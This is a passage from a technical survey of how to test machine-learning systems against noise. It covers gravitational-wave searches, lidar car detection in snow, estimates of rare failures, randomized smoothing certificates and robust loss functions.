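Real detector noise contains glitches, short bursts from the equipment or its surroundings, and some look like the brief signal of two heavy black holes merging. The Jena network examined the data in steps of 0.1 seconds, which makes about 26 million windows a month. A threshold that allows one false alarm a month depends on the one or two noise windows that score highest, so a few glitches can raise it enough to hide real signals, even if the network handles all other noise perfectly. Conventional searches guard against glitches by checking auxiliary sensors that record disturbances, testing whether the whole waveform fits the template, and requiring the signal to reach both observatories at nearly the same time.

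The noise is also coloured, and its spectrum drifts. Most searches first whiten the data, dividing the amplitude at each frequency by the estimated noise amplitude there. Nagarajan and Messenger (2025) point out in *Identifying and Mitigating Machine Learning Biases for the Gravitational Wave Detection Problem* that whitening assumes the estimated noise spectrum is exact and the noise is stationary, and neither is true for a real detector.

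Schäfer and colleagues suspect that glitches caused most of the loss in real noise. The challenge results support this, since the Jena network reached 94% of PyCBC's distance both in set 2, where the PSD stayed fixed, and in set 3, where it changed. However, the PSD in set 3 changed only between stretches of at least two hours. Faster drift first appeared in set 4, together with the glitches, so the comparison cannot fully separate their effects.

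All four learned searches had been optimised for set 4, and the Jena group had trained on recorded noise, so lack of exposure to real noise was not the problem either. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that the Jena network's simpler design limited what it could learn about glitches. The Thessaloniki group found that training on real noise also prepared a network for the simulated sets, but training on set 2 prepared it less well for real noise.

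### Learned searches in 2025 and 2026

Learned searches have since caught up with PyCBC's result on set 4. AresGW, the successor to the Thessaloniki network, reached 1,575 megaparsecs at one false alarm a month, against 1,544 for PyCBC. But the organisers had run PyCBC in a standard configuration, without tuning it to the masses in the test.

A lead of 2% could also be luck. Koloniari, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Sensitivity Evaluations for Gravitational Wave Detection Algorithms*, tested AresGW on 28 month-long datasets made from real noise. At one false alarm a month, it detected between 2,852 and 2,949 mergers when only the signals were redrawn, and between 1,668 and 3,470 when only the noise changed. The sensitive distance varied much less, from 1,459 to 1,575 megaparsecs, partly because taking a cube root shrinks differences and partly because heavier mergers are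 given more weight. A merger with a chirp mass of 40 solar masses counts 32 times as much as one with 10, so a search can miss many light mergers with little loss of sensitive distance.

Koloniari and colleagues also found that the month of real "noise" used in the test still contained about ten mergers. The organisers had removed the mergers listed in one catalogue, but astronomers identified these others later. Each one that a search detects counts as a false alarm, which raises the threshold for everything else. After Koloniari and colleagues removed them, AresGW's average count rose from 2,913 to 3,471, but its sensitive distance rose by only 1%.

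Nagarajan and Messenger's learned search, Sage, found 11.2% more mergers than PyCBC in set 4 at one false alarm a month, and 48% more than the best earlier learned search. The result is promising but probably somewhat inflated, because they chose among five saved versions of the network by counting detections on the test data. They also warn against reading too much into such comparisons. A network that has in effect learned only heavy mergers has fewer ways to raise a false alarm, so it can use a lower threshold and find more heavy mergers than a broader search.

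Searches of whole observing runs look for real signals instead of artificial ones. In *A machine learning-enabled search for binary black hole mergers*, Marx, Benoit and colleagues (2025) found about as many candidates in LIGO's third run as individual matched-filter searches had, and they describe learned searches as useful alongside those searches. According to *A Search for Binary Black Hole Mergers in LIGO O1-O3 Data* (2025), two earlier learned searches of that run had found 40 and 38 of the 65 catalogued mergers for which both LIGO detectors had data. The search in *Searching for binary black hole mergers with deep learning* (2025), which applies a network to matched-filter output, recovered 31 catalogued events and found one new candidate. It was about as sensitive as existing searches to heavy black holes and less sensitive to light ones.

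Training on real noise has also transferred to simulated noise in searches for merging neutron stars, whose signals last much longer. A network trained on real noise in *AI-enabled gravitational-waves searches for binary neutron stars at optimal sensitivity* (2026) outperformed earlier learned searches in both real and Gaussian noise.

Some new methods have been tested only on simulated data. *Hybrid algorithm combining matched filtering and convolutional neural networks* (2025) reports a distance of 2,428 megaparsecs on set 1, or 97% of PyCBC's. The Jena network had reached 95% on that set, so the figure gives little indication of how the method would perform with glitches. *Deep Learning Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2026) adds artificial glitches to Gaussian noise, but acknowledges that the method still needs to be demonstrated on real data.

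### Why detection improved in heavier snow

Simulated snow for laser scanners usually consists of false points and weakened returns, so adding more of it makes detectors perform worse. Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, found the opposite trend in real snowfall. They used two sets of recordings from winter roads. WADS-3D, from Michigan, has 4,100 labelled frames from a 64-channel scanner and includes very heavy snow. CADC, from Canada, has 7,000 frames from a 32-channel scanner.

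Yang and Bos estimated the snowfall in each frame with a filter that picks out isolated, weak returns, which are typical of snowflakes. They sorted the frames into bins by the number of these returns, with a similar number of cars in each bin, and ran five detectors of different designs. For WADS-3D, the detectors had trained only on clear-weather data. For CADC, Yang and Bos trained them further on half of the frames, with the snowflakes filtered out. They scored the detectors by average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more cars with fewer false detections and has a maximum of 100. Average precision rose with snow intensity for all five detectors on WADS-3D. It also rose on CADC, but more erratically.

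Filtering the snowflakes out of the test frames and rerunning the detectors raised average precision on WADS-3D by 6.7% on average, and the upward trend remained. On CADC, filtering made almost no difference to the scores or the trend. Falling snow therefore harmed the detectors on WADS-3D, but something that increased along with it helped them more.

The most likely candidate is the number of laser points each car returned. This number's correlation with snow level was 0.82 on WADS-3D and 0.73 on CADC, while the distance to the cars on WADS-3D showed no significant trend. Yang and Bos suggest that snow on a car makes it larger and covers its glossy paint, which reflects much of the laser light away, with a matt surface that scatters more of it back. They cite their own controlled measurements of snow-covered cars as support. Flakes very close to a car may also add points to its outline,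 and snow on bushes and kerbs may simplify the background.

The explanation is less certain than the filtering result. The p-value reported for the correlation of 0.82 corresponds to only ten bins, and the frames with heavy snow may differ in other ways, such as the angle from which the scanner saw the cars. But the problem for testing remains whichever explanation is right. Suppose a detector finds 80% of cars with many points and 40% of cars with few, and heavy snow lowers both figures by 5 percentage points. If the share of cars with many points also rises from 30% to 60%, the overall detection rate rises from 52% to 59%. A chart of detection rate by snow level would show an improvement, even though snow made both groups of cars harder to detect.

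Comparing cars with similar point counts would reveal the harm in this example, but it would also hide any real benefit from snow lying on the cars. This comparison therefore suits an engineer who wants to know whether the detector tolerates snowflakes. Estimating how often a vehicle will miss a car on a snowy day requires the overall rate, measured in places like those where the vehicle will drive.

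Tests with real noise can also overstate its effect. Yang and Bos cite a study that found drops of up to 50% in vehicle detection under heavy snow, but the study combined four datasets from different scanners, so some of that drop may come from the equipment.

### Simulated and recorded driving conditions

*S2R-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares simulation with reality across many conditions. The team drove about 700 kilometres in Beijing during the winter of 2023–24 with a camera, a laser scanner and two radars. Their labelled data cover 10,117 frames, including light and moderate snow, fog, strong light, tunnels, blurred images and misaligned sensors. They made the simulated versions by applying four published corruption programs to clean recordings.

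The study tested three detectors: PointPillars, which takes points from the scanner or a radar; SMOKE, which takes camera images; and Focals Conv, which combines images with points. A simulation counted as good if the detector's average precision was within 30% of its value on real data. This standard is loose enough that the detectors' ranking can change. For example, if two detectors score 50 and 45 on real data but 36 and 58 in simulation, both simulations count as good even though the order is reversed.

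The study gives no rank correlation, but its scores allow some comparisons. These are PointPillars' results for cars after training on clean data, with one of the radars and one of the corruption programs:

| Condition | Scanner, real | Radar, real | Scanner, simulated | Radar, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light snow | 54.05 | 32.57 | 25.59 | 29.36 |
| Moderate snow | 58.23 | 44.05 | 22.74 | 28.44 |
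| Fog | 37.63 | 8.99 | 24.42 | 28.58 |
| Strong light | 31.07 | 17.11 | 24.59 | 1.54 |
| Tunnel | 67.39 | 60.88 | 34.37 | 27.37 |

The scanner beat the radar in every real condition. In the simulation, the radar beat the scanner in snow and fog, so an engineer who used the simulated scores to choose a sensor for snow or fog would have picked the worse one. The simulation also poorly predicted which conditions would be more difficult. With misalignment counted as a sixth condition, it put 9 of the 15 pairs of conditions in the same order as the scanner's real results, while guessing would get about half right.

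Simulated data was no more reliable for choosing a detector. On simulated scanner data from every program, Focals Conv scored slightly higher than PointPillars in snow, fog and strong light. In real recordings, Focals Conv also scored higher in moderate snow and strong light, but PointPillars led by 10 points in light snow.

Camera images are the closest case to ImageNet-C. SMOKE scored 7.9 in real fog and 15 on real images blurred by mist or dust, compared with 23 to 39 in simulations of each condition. Wang and colleagues describe modelling the mist or dust blur with Gaussian noise, but random errors in each pixel are a poor substitute for a misted lens.

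These comparisons are weak evidence against the simulators. SMOKE scores 38.78 in all six conditions simulated with one program, as would happen if the program had left the images unchanged. PointPillars' score of 33.20 recurs in the same way for the scanner. If that is its score on unaltered data, the clean drives were harder than the real snowy ones, and differences in traffic account for much of the gap. The data may also contain copying errors, since two detectors have identical scores in real fog. Wang and colleagues, like Yang and Bos, found higher scanner scores in moderate snow than in light snow, but the recordings come from different drives, so this does not confirm the effect of snow on cars.

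### What a synthetic test has to match

Synthetic noise must first match the tail of the real noise, as far out as the system's operating point. If a search allows one false alarm among 26 million windows, a simulation that reproduces the noise well only down to probabilities of one in a thousand is of little use for predicting the result. The required accuracy grows as the allowed false-alarm rate falls. Between simulated and real noise, the Thessaloniki network's relative distance fell by 1.5 percentage points at 100 false alarms a month and by 8 points at one a month. Simulated glitches need realistic shapes as well as realistic numbers and sizes, because a glitch does the most damage when its shape resembles a signal.

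The synthetic noise also has to have the same spectrum as the real noise. Two systems can be equally robust to white noise but differ under coloured noise, as the averaging and differencing filters described earlier do. If the spectrum drifts in use, the test also needs a range of spectra, as in set 3 of the gravitational-wave challenge.

A comparison of synthetic and real noise should change only the noise. The challenge organisers added simulated mergers to recorded noise, so they knew the correct answers and could keep the signal population fixed. Engineers can similarly test a camera's read noise by adding recorded dark frames to clean photographs. This method works only when the noise adds to the signal, which rules out fog and snow. For these conditions, the best comparison would be between recordings of the same scene with and without the fog or snow. Yang and Bos instead removed the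 snowflakes from a recording, which isolates one part of the effect.

### The case for synthetic tests

Synthetic noise has a known strength. By contrast, Yang and Bos had to estimate snowfall from the output of a filter, and Wang and colleagues distinguished only light from moderate snow. With a noise generator, an engineer can change one parameter at a time and find the level at which a network starts to fail. The engineer can also apply the noise to the same inputs for every network, which removes the differences in traffic that make the driving results hard to interpret.

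An experiment with generated noise is repeatable, and only computing time limits its length. The gravitational-wave challenge had 81 days of usable real noise from both detectors. To measure false-alarm rates much below one in 81 days, astronomers have to reuse the recordings by shifting one detector's data in time relative to the other's. Generated noise also contains no undiscovered mergers. The AresGW counts show that tests with real noise can mislead too, especially when they use only one month of it.

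Synthetic tests also take less work to prepare, because a program can copy the labels of clean data to thousands of degraded versions, whereas real data require someone to wait for the right weather, drive and label each frame. They suit early development, when engineers want to compare many designs and find out which kinds of noise harm them. They are less safe for eliminating designs, since one of the weakest networks in the challenge's simulated noise came second among the learned searches in real noise. Final selection needs noise recorded in the conditions of use, preferably from several separate periods.

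## Estimating rare failures and proving bounds

Averages such as the mean corruption error are a poor way to summarise test results when the failures that matter are rare, even if the test uses noise recorded in the conditions of use. If the errors have heavy tails, the average may never converge.

### When the average error does not settle

Suppose that a learned filter estimates the position of a moving object, and that $e_i$ is its error in test $i$. Engineers usually report the root-mean-square error,

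$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i^2}.$$

If the errors have finite variance, the RMSE approaches a fixed value as $N$ grows. If they follow an alpha-stable distribution with $\alpha$ below 2, the measured variance does not converge, and the typical RMSE grows as $N^{1/\alpha - 1/2}$. Making the test a thousand times longer roughly triples the typical RMSE for $\alpha = 1.5$ and multiplies it by about 32 for Cauchy errors, so two teams could report very different figures for the same filter.

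Estimates of the mean squared error can still converge slowly when the errors have finite variance. If the errors follow a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, running a thousand times more tests makes the estimate only about ten times more precise, instead of 32 times. Classifiers do not have this problem, because each answer counts as either right or wrong.

The median absolute error $m$, defined by $P(|e| \le m) = \tfrac12$, exists for any distribution and settles quickly, but it gives no information about the tail. A high quantile does:

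$$q_p = \min\{x : P(|e| \le x) \ge p\}.$$

If Gaussian and Cauchy errors both have a median size of 1, the 99% quantiles of their sizes are 3.8 and 64, respectively. But the estimate of $q_p$ depends on the few errors near and beyond it, and a test with 10,000 errors has only about ten above the 99.9% quantile.

Expected shortfall is the average size of the errors beyond the quantile:

$$\mathrm{ES}_p = \frac{1}{1-p}\int_p^1 q_u\,du.$$

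Expected shortfall at the 99% level is the mean size of the errors beyond the 99% quantile. For Gaussian errors it is only 12% larger than that quantile. If the chance of an error above $x$ falls as $x^{-a}$ with $a > 1$, it is about $a/(a-1)$ times the quantile, which gives 1.5 for $a = 3$ and 3 for $a = 1.5$. For Cauchy errors it is infinite, so quantiles are the better choice when an engineer suspects tails that heavy.

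For a detector, the natural measure is the miss rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. If $S$ is the detector's score, the engineer chooses the threshold $t$ so that noise alone exceeds it with probability $f$, and then measures the misses:

$$P(S \ge t \mid \text{noise}) = f, \qquad \text{miss rate} = P(S < t \mid \text{target}).$$

Heavy tails raise the threshold $t$ needed to hold a given false-alarm rate, so the detector misses more targets. In the spiky sea clutter described earlier, with $\nu = 0.5$, a false-alarm rate of one in a million requires a threshold of 95 times the mean clutter power, compared with 13.8 times in Gaussian clutter. If a target's echo power is exponentially distributed with a mean of 50 times the mean clutter power, and we ignore the clutter's own contribution to the echo, the detector misses the target 24% of the time at the lower threshold and 85% of the time at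 the higher one.

### How many trials a low failure rate needs

A system that fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial gets through $n$ trials without failing with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because $-\ln 0.05$ is very nearly 3. With any higher failure rate, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. So $n$ trials without a failure bound the rate at about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, and showing that it lies below one in a million takes about 3 million trials.

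One failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, and two raise it to $6.3/n$. Even a system that fails once in 2 million trials, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3 million trials without a failure. For such a system to pass reliably, an engineer has to plan a longer test that tolerates a few failures.

Three million frames sounds easy to collect, since a camera running at 30 frames per second records them in 28 hours. But neighbouring frames share the same scene, lighting and slow noise, so they tend to fail together. If $\rho_k$ is the correlation between failures $k$ frames apart, the effective number of trials is roughly

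$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + 2\sum_k \rho_k}.$$

As in the earlier example of averaging coloured noise, a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring frames divides the effective number of independent frames by 19. For a test made up of separate drives with $m$ frames each and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two frames of a drive, the divisor is $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 1,000 drives of 3,000 frames and a correlation of 0.1, the 3 million frames are equivalent to about 10,000 independent ones, and the bound rises from one in a million to about 3 in 10,000.

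A test without failures gives no estimate of how failures correlate, so the cautious choice is to count each drive as one trial. A thousand drives without a failure then show that fewer than about 0.3% of drives contain one.

### Using a known noise model

When engineers know the noise distribution, they can simulate rare noise more often than it occurs and correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. The engineer draws noise $n_i$ from a distribution $q$ that causes more failures than the true distribution $p$, and weights each failure by the ratio of the two densities:

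$$\hat P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{failure}]\,\frac{p(n_i)}{q(n_i)}.$$

Suppose a system fails whenever a single Gaussian noise value exceeds 5 standard deviations, which has a probability of 2.9 in 10 million. Estimating this probability to within about 10% takes around 350 million ordinary draws. If the centre of the distribution is moved to 5 standard deviations, half the draws cause failures and fewer than 600 are enough.

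Importance sampling rarely achieves such gains on images. Widening the noise by 10% on each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image makes the average squared weight about $10^{1000}$, so a few draws would dominate the estimate. With heavy-tailed noise, the weights can also have infinite variance if $q$ has much lighter tails than $p$. Knowing roughly where the failures lie helps. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019) proposes computing a region that contains all the failures, and may contain other inputs too, then applying importance sampling to it.

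Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, avoid the weights with multilevel splitting. Let $s$ be the best wrong score minus the correct score, so that the network fails when $s \ge 0$. Their method draws 10,000 noisy inputs and keeps the tenth with the highest $s$. It copies these until there are 10,000 again and moves each copy by small random steps that follow the noise distribution but never take $s$ below the level reached. Then it repeats the selection. With levels $L_0 = -\infty < L_1 < \dots < L_K = 0$, the failure probability is a product of manageable ones:

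$$P(s \ge 0) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}).$$

Splitting can estimate a failure rate of one in a million using six levels, where the probability of reaching each level from the one before is one tenth. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes splitting as a way to approximate the ideal importance-sampling distribution without choosing a formula for it, and adds that it scales better to many dimensions.

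Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification, which proves whether any failure exists, had shown that the network could violate 172 of 500 requirements. Plain sampling with 10 billion inputs per requirement missed the 8 rarest violations. Splitting found all 172, typically in 3 seconds instead of 3 minutes. On an image classifier with 2 million parameters, splitting's estimates agreed with those from plain sampling wherever failures were common enough to compare.

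Splitting saves more network runs when failures are rarer. With 1,000 steps per copy, the collision test ran the network about 10 million times per level, or 60 million times for a failure rate of one in a million. Plain sampling would find about 60 failures with the same number of runs, which is adequate. At a rate of one in 10 billion, splitting needs about 100 million runs, while plain sampling needs a trillion to find 100 failures. Both figures are for noise around a single input, so a whole test set needs far more runs.

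### A quantile of the error under noise

Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, propose a simpler measure that treats the network as a black box. They add Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the inputs of a test set and compute the mean squared error over the set, $\mathrm{MSE}_\epsilon$. Repeating this with fresh noise gives a distribution of errors, and the measure is its upper quantile:

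$$\rho(\sigma, \alpha) = \min\{\theta : P(\mathrm{MSE}_\epsilon \le \theta) \ge 1 - \alpha\}.$$

With the significance level $\alpha$ (not a tail parameter here) set to 0.05, $\rho$ is the error that the network stays within in 95% of noise draws. Dividing $\rho$ by the error without noise and plotting the ratio against $\sigma$ gives a robustness curve.

The experiments covered five data sets and small networks with two or three hidden layers. Levene and Harris raised $\sigma$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, in units of each input's own standard deviation, and left categories such as sex unchanged. For classifiers they replaced the squared error with the Brier score, which applies it to the predicted probabilities. The curves closely followed the Gompertz function, an S-shaped growth curve. To compare data sets, Levene and Harris rescaled every fitted curve to run from 0 to 1 and calculated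 how much of the noise range it spent below the others. These are the results with noise on all numerical inputs:

| Data set | Noise level that doubled the error | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|
| US cancer deaths by year | 0.055 | 0.99 |
| Flu vaccination in 31 countries | 0.073 | 0.66 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Heart disease diagnosis | above 1 | 0.28 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.15 | 0.17 |

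The index ranks the cancer-deaths network as the most robust, although it needed the least noise to double its error. Its only input is the calendar year, and noise of about half a year doubled the error. The two measures disagree because the rescaling removes the height of each curve. The fitted curve for cancer deaths levels off at 242 times the original error, compared with about twice for heart disease. The noise level that doubles the error is the more useful figure.

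The measure is also less sensitive to rare failures than its use of a quantile suggests. It averages over the test set first, then takes the quantile over noise draws. With independent noise on 1,000 digit images, the average hardly changes from draw to draw, so its 95% quantile lies close to its mean, and an occasional large error on one image barely affects it. Taking the quantile over individual errors would fix this. Levene and Harris tested only Gaussian noise. With infinite-variance errors, their quantile would still exist, but it would grow with the size of the test set, as the RMSE does.

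### Randomised smoothing

All these methods estimate how often random noise causes failures. Randomised smoothing instead proves that no change below a certain size can alter a classifier's answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the standard version. It measures the size of a change by its Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the input values, and works as follows:

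1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input 100 times, classify each noisy copy, and note the most frequent label.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many receive that label.
3. From the count, calculate a lower limit $p$ for the label's true probability, with 99.9% confidence.
4. If $p$ exceeds one half, return the label with the certified radius $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Otherwise abstain.

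Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative Gaussian distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is $0.5 \times 2.33$, or about 1.16. The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the network's answer on a single copy.

The proof covers all classifiers that give the label with probability $p$ around the input. The vote is most fragile when the classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the change in the input. Moving the input by a distance $d$ towards that boundary lowers the label's probability to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $d$ is less than $R$. The proof requires no knowledge of the network beyond $p$, and nobody can certify a larger radius without such knowledge.

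The sample-size problem returns here. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit is only 0.99993, and the radius cannot exceed $3.8\sigma$. On 500 ImageNet photographs, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, Cohen and colleagues obtained these results with the best $\sigma$ for each radius:

| $\sigma$ | Correct (%) | Radius | Correct and certified at that radius (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 0.5 | 49 |
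| 0.5 | 57 | 1 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 2 | 19 |
| 1 | 44 | 3 | 12 |

More smoothing noise allows larger certified radii but destroys detail, even though the underlying network was trained with Gaussian noise. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds, compared with 0.15 seconds for a vote over 100 noisy copies without a certificate. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) still calls randomized smoothing the state of the art for certifying images against changes of limited Euclidean norm.

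### Why the radius is a weak guide to random noise

A certified radius of 1.16 is much smaller than the norm of ordinary sensor noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each of 150,528 values has a norm of about $0.1\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or 39, which is 33 times the radius. White noise would fall within the radius only if its standard deviation were at most about 0.003, which is less than one grey level of an 8-bit image.

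Noise of 0.1 may still leave the answer unchanged. A worst-case change lies entirely in the most harmful direction, whereas white noise spreads over all directions and has a standard deviation of only 0.1 along any one of them. If the boundary is flat and lies 1.16 away, the chance of crossing it is $\Phi(-11.6)$, which is practically zero. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves that for nearly flat boundaries, the distance to an error in a random direction is around $\sqrt{d}$ times the worst-case distance, where $d$ is the number of input values. For this image the factor is 388. But the certificate is also compatible with a boundary that curves sharply just outside the certified ball, in which case noise could cause errors most of the time.

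*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) offers the best objection to this pessimism. If the decision boundary is flat, a 1% error rate in Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel implies that the nearest error is 0.23 from the clean image, although on small CIFAR-10 images the noise has a typical norm of about 5.54. Most of the image classifiers tested lay close to this relationship, so networks whose nearest errors were farther away also tended to tolerate more random noise. The link is loose, however, as training on Gaussian noise improved noise tolerance more than adversarial training did but increased the distance to the nearest error less.

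For an engineer interested in random noise, the probability measured during smoothing is more useful than the radius derived from it. The network labels 99% of copies consistently under noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 per value, which has a norm of 194. Converting that probability into a radius of 1.16 gives a guarantee against attackers but discards much of the information about random noise.

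Coloured noise weakens the $\sqrt{d}$ protection. If noise with a norm of 39 consists entirely of one offset for each of the 224 rows, its standard deviation along each of these row patterns is 2.6 instead of 0.1, and a network sensitive to banding would have much less protection. The certificate holds for any change with a norm below the radius, whatever the noise's colour or tails, but that radius is a severe limit for impulsive noise. A spike that moves one value from 0 to 1 has a norm of 1, which is within the radius of 1.16, but two such spikes have a norm of 1.41 and exceed it.

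### Smoothing with other noise

The engineer chooses the smoothing noise, so it need not resemble the sensor's noise. Making it heavy-tailed changes the shape of the region that the method can certify, but does not by itself protect against heavy-tailed sensor noise.

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, tried uniform, exponential and heavy-tailed power-law noise. None beat Gaussian noise for changes measured by the Euclidean norm. For changes measured by the sum of absolute values, uniform noise was best. At a radius of 1, it certified 49% of ImageNet photographs, against 40% for the earlier method with Laplace noise. Power-law noise could match uniform noise but not exceed it. Limits on the number of changed values would suit impulsive noise better, and Yang and colleagues cite separate smoothing methods that certify robustness under such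 limits. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, also designed non-Gaussian noise for several norms and found that choosing the noise involves a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

Changing the smoothing distribution has limited potential. In tests with generalised Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) found that the probability of the top class depended on the variance of the noise rather than its shape. Yang and colleagues proved that if a method uses only the label probabilities, the largest change per input value that it can usefully certify shrinks as $1/\sqrt{d}$ for any noise distribution, where $d$ is the number of input values. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) explores a way around this limit by collecting extra information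 about the classifier with a different noise distribution from the one used for smoothing.

The nearest equivalent of coloured noise is Gaussian smoothing with a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (2021) applies to spam detection. The certified region becomes an ellipsoid:

$$\sqrt{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta} < \Phi^{-1}(p).$$

For the two pixels with a correlation of 0.9 used earlier, and $p = 0.99$, the certified region extends 3.2 units along changes in overall brightness and 0.74 along differences between the pixels. In the spam tests, smoothing with non-uniform noise certified more samples than smoothing with uniform noise. If a sensor is known to drift mainly at low frequencies, an engineer could stretch the region in that direction, provided the network still classifies well under such noise.

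### What the guarantees assume about noise shift

The $3/n$ bound assumes that the trials come from the same distribution as the readings in use. If only the mix of conditions changes, and no condition becomes more than ten times as common as it was in the test, the failure rate can rise at most tenfold and the bound becomes $30/n$. This argument does not cover conditions that were absent from the test.

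Importance sampling and splitting assume that the noise model is right far into the tail. If the real noise follows the Student-t distribution that was compared with a Gaussian earlier, a system that fails when noise exceeds 5 standard deviations will fail about 5,600 times as often as a Gaussian model predicts. Running more simulations with the Gaussian model cannot reveal this error. Results at one noise level also do not carry over to another. Webb and colleagues tracked a digit classifier as it was trained to resist small changes to its input. Its robustness to changes of up to 0.2 per pixel improved, but its robustness to changes of 0.3 began to decline after about 20 passes through the data.

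A smoothing certificate needs no model of the sensor noise, because the engineer generates the smoothing noise. But it guarantees only that the answer stays the same around a given reading, and a shift may already have made that answer wrong. Similarly, the share of certified correct answers on a test set applies only to inputs like those in the set. Even a shift that people would barely notice can move a reading outside the certified region. For example, an offset of 1% of the pixel range on every value has a norm of 3.9.

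## Loss functions that limit the pull of outliers

When a network is trained with squared error, one outlier can outweigh hundreds of good values. A robust loss limits this effect. It can greatly improve what the network learns from corrupted data, but it helps much less with sensor noise after training.

### How hard each example pulls

Let $r = z - f(y)$ be the residual and $\rho(r)$ the loss. In gradient descent, each training example moves the weights $w$ in the direction

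$$\psi(r)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}, \qquad \psi(r) = \frac{d\rho}{dr}.$$

The function $\psi$ is proportional to the influence function of the loss. For squared error, $\tfrac12 r^2$, the influence is proportional to $r$, so it grows without limit. Under the Gaussian assumption behind squared error, a residual of 50 standard deviations is practically impossible, so the most probable fit moves far from the other data to shrink it.

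Other noise distributions lead to other losses in the same way, through the negative logarithm of their density. *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025) matches absolute error to Laplace noise, whose density falls exponentially with the size of the error, and logarithmic losses to Cauchy and Student-t noise. The last column below sets every scale to 1 and the degrees of freedom $\nu$ to 5:

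| Loss | $\rho(r)$ | Influence $\psi(r)$ | Influence at $r = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | $\tfrac12 r^2$ | $r$ | 50 |
| Absolute error | $\lvert r\rvert$ | $\operatorname{sign}(r)$ | 1 |
| Huber | $\tfrac12 r^2$ up to $\lvert r\rvert = \delta$, then $\delta\lvert r\rvert - \tfrac12\delta^2$ | $r$ up to $\lvert r\rvert = \delta$, then $\delta\operatorname{sign}(r)$ | 1 |
| Cauchy | $\ln(1 + r^2/c^2)$ | $2r/(c^2 + r^2)$ | 0.04 |
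| Student-t | $\tfrac{\nu+1}{2}\ln\left(1 + r^2/(\nu c^2)\right)$ | $(\nu+1)\,r/(\nu c^2 + r^2)$ | 0.12 |
| Welsch | $1 - e^{-r^2/(2c^2)}$ | $(r/c^2)\,e^{-r^2/(2c^2)}$ | practically 0 |

With absolute error and the Huber loss, an outlier's influence has a fixed maximum, however far away the outlier lies. With the Cauchy, Welsch and Student-t losses, the influence rises to a peak, then falls towards zero, which statisticians call redescending. The peak is at $|r| = c$ for the Cauchy and Welsch losses and at $|r| = c\sqrt{\nu}$ for the Student-t loss. As $\nu$ grows, the Student-t loss approaches squared error.

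The Welsch loss is also called correntropy. The correntropy of two signals is, up to a constant factor, the average of $e^{-r^2/(2c^2)}$ over their differences $r$, so it measures how often they nearly agree. Maximising correntropy is the same as minimising the average Welsch loss.

### Five readings of one quantity

Suppose that a sensor measures the same quantity five times and returns 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.2 and 60. The estimate $m$ that minimises the total loss lies where the pulls of the readings balance:

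$$\sum_i \psi(x_i - m) = 0.$$

Squared error gives the mean, 19.98, which is far from every reading. With a Huber threshold of 1, the spike pulls the estimate upwards with a force of 1, and each of the other four readings pulls with a force equal to its residual. These forces balance when $(39.9 - 4m) + 1 = 0$, which gives an estimate of about 10.2. Absolute error gives the median, 10.0. The Cauchy loss with a scale of 1 gives 9.98, and the Welsch loss gives 9.97, the same as leaving out the spike.

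If the spike were 600 instead of 60, the mean would rise to 128. The Huber estimate and the median would not change, and the Cauchy estimate would move slightly closer to the four good readings.

Robustness reduces precision when the noise is Gaussian. The median of many Gaussian readings has a variance 57% larger than the mean's, so it needs 57% more data for the same precision. But for Student-t noise with 3 degrees of freedom, the median's variance is 38% smaller than the mean's.

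### Choosing the scale and finding the minimum

All the robust losses in the table except absolute error have a scale that separates ordinary residuals from outliers, and a poorly chosen scale can undo the benefit. In the five-reading example, a Huber threshold of 10 gives an estimate of 12.5, and any threshold above about 40 gives the mean. A very small threshold gives an estimate close to the median, which is less precise than the mean in Gaussian noise. *Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the choice of scale as a trade-off between efficiency and robustness.

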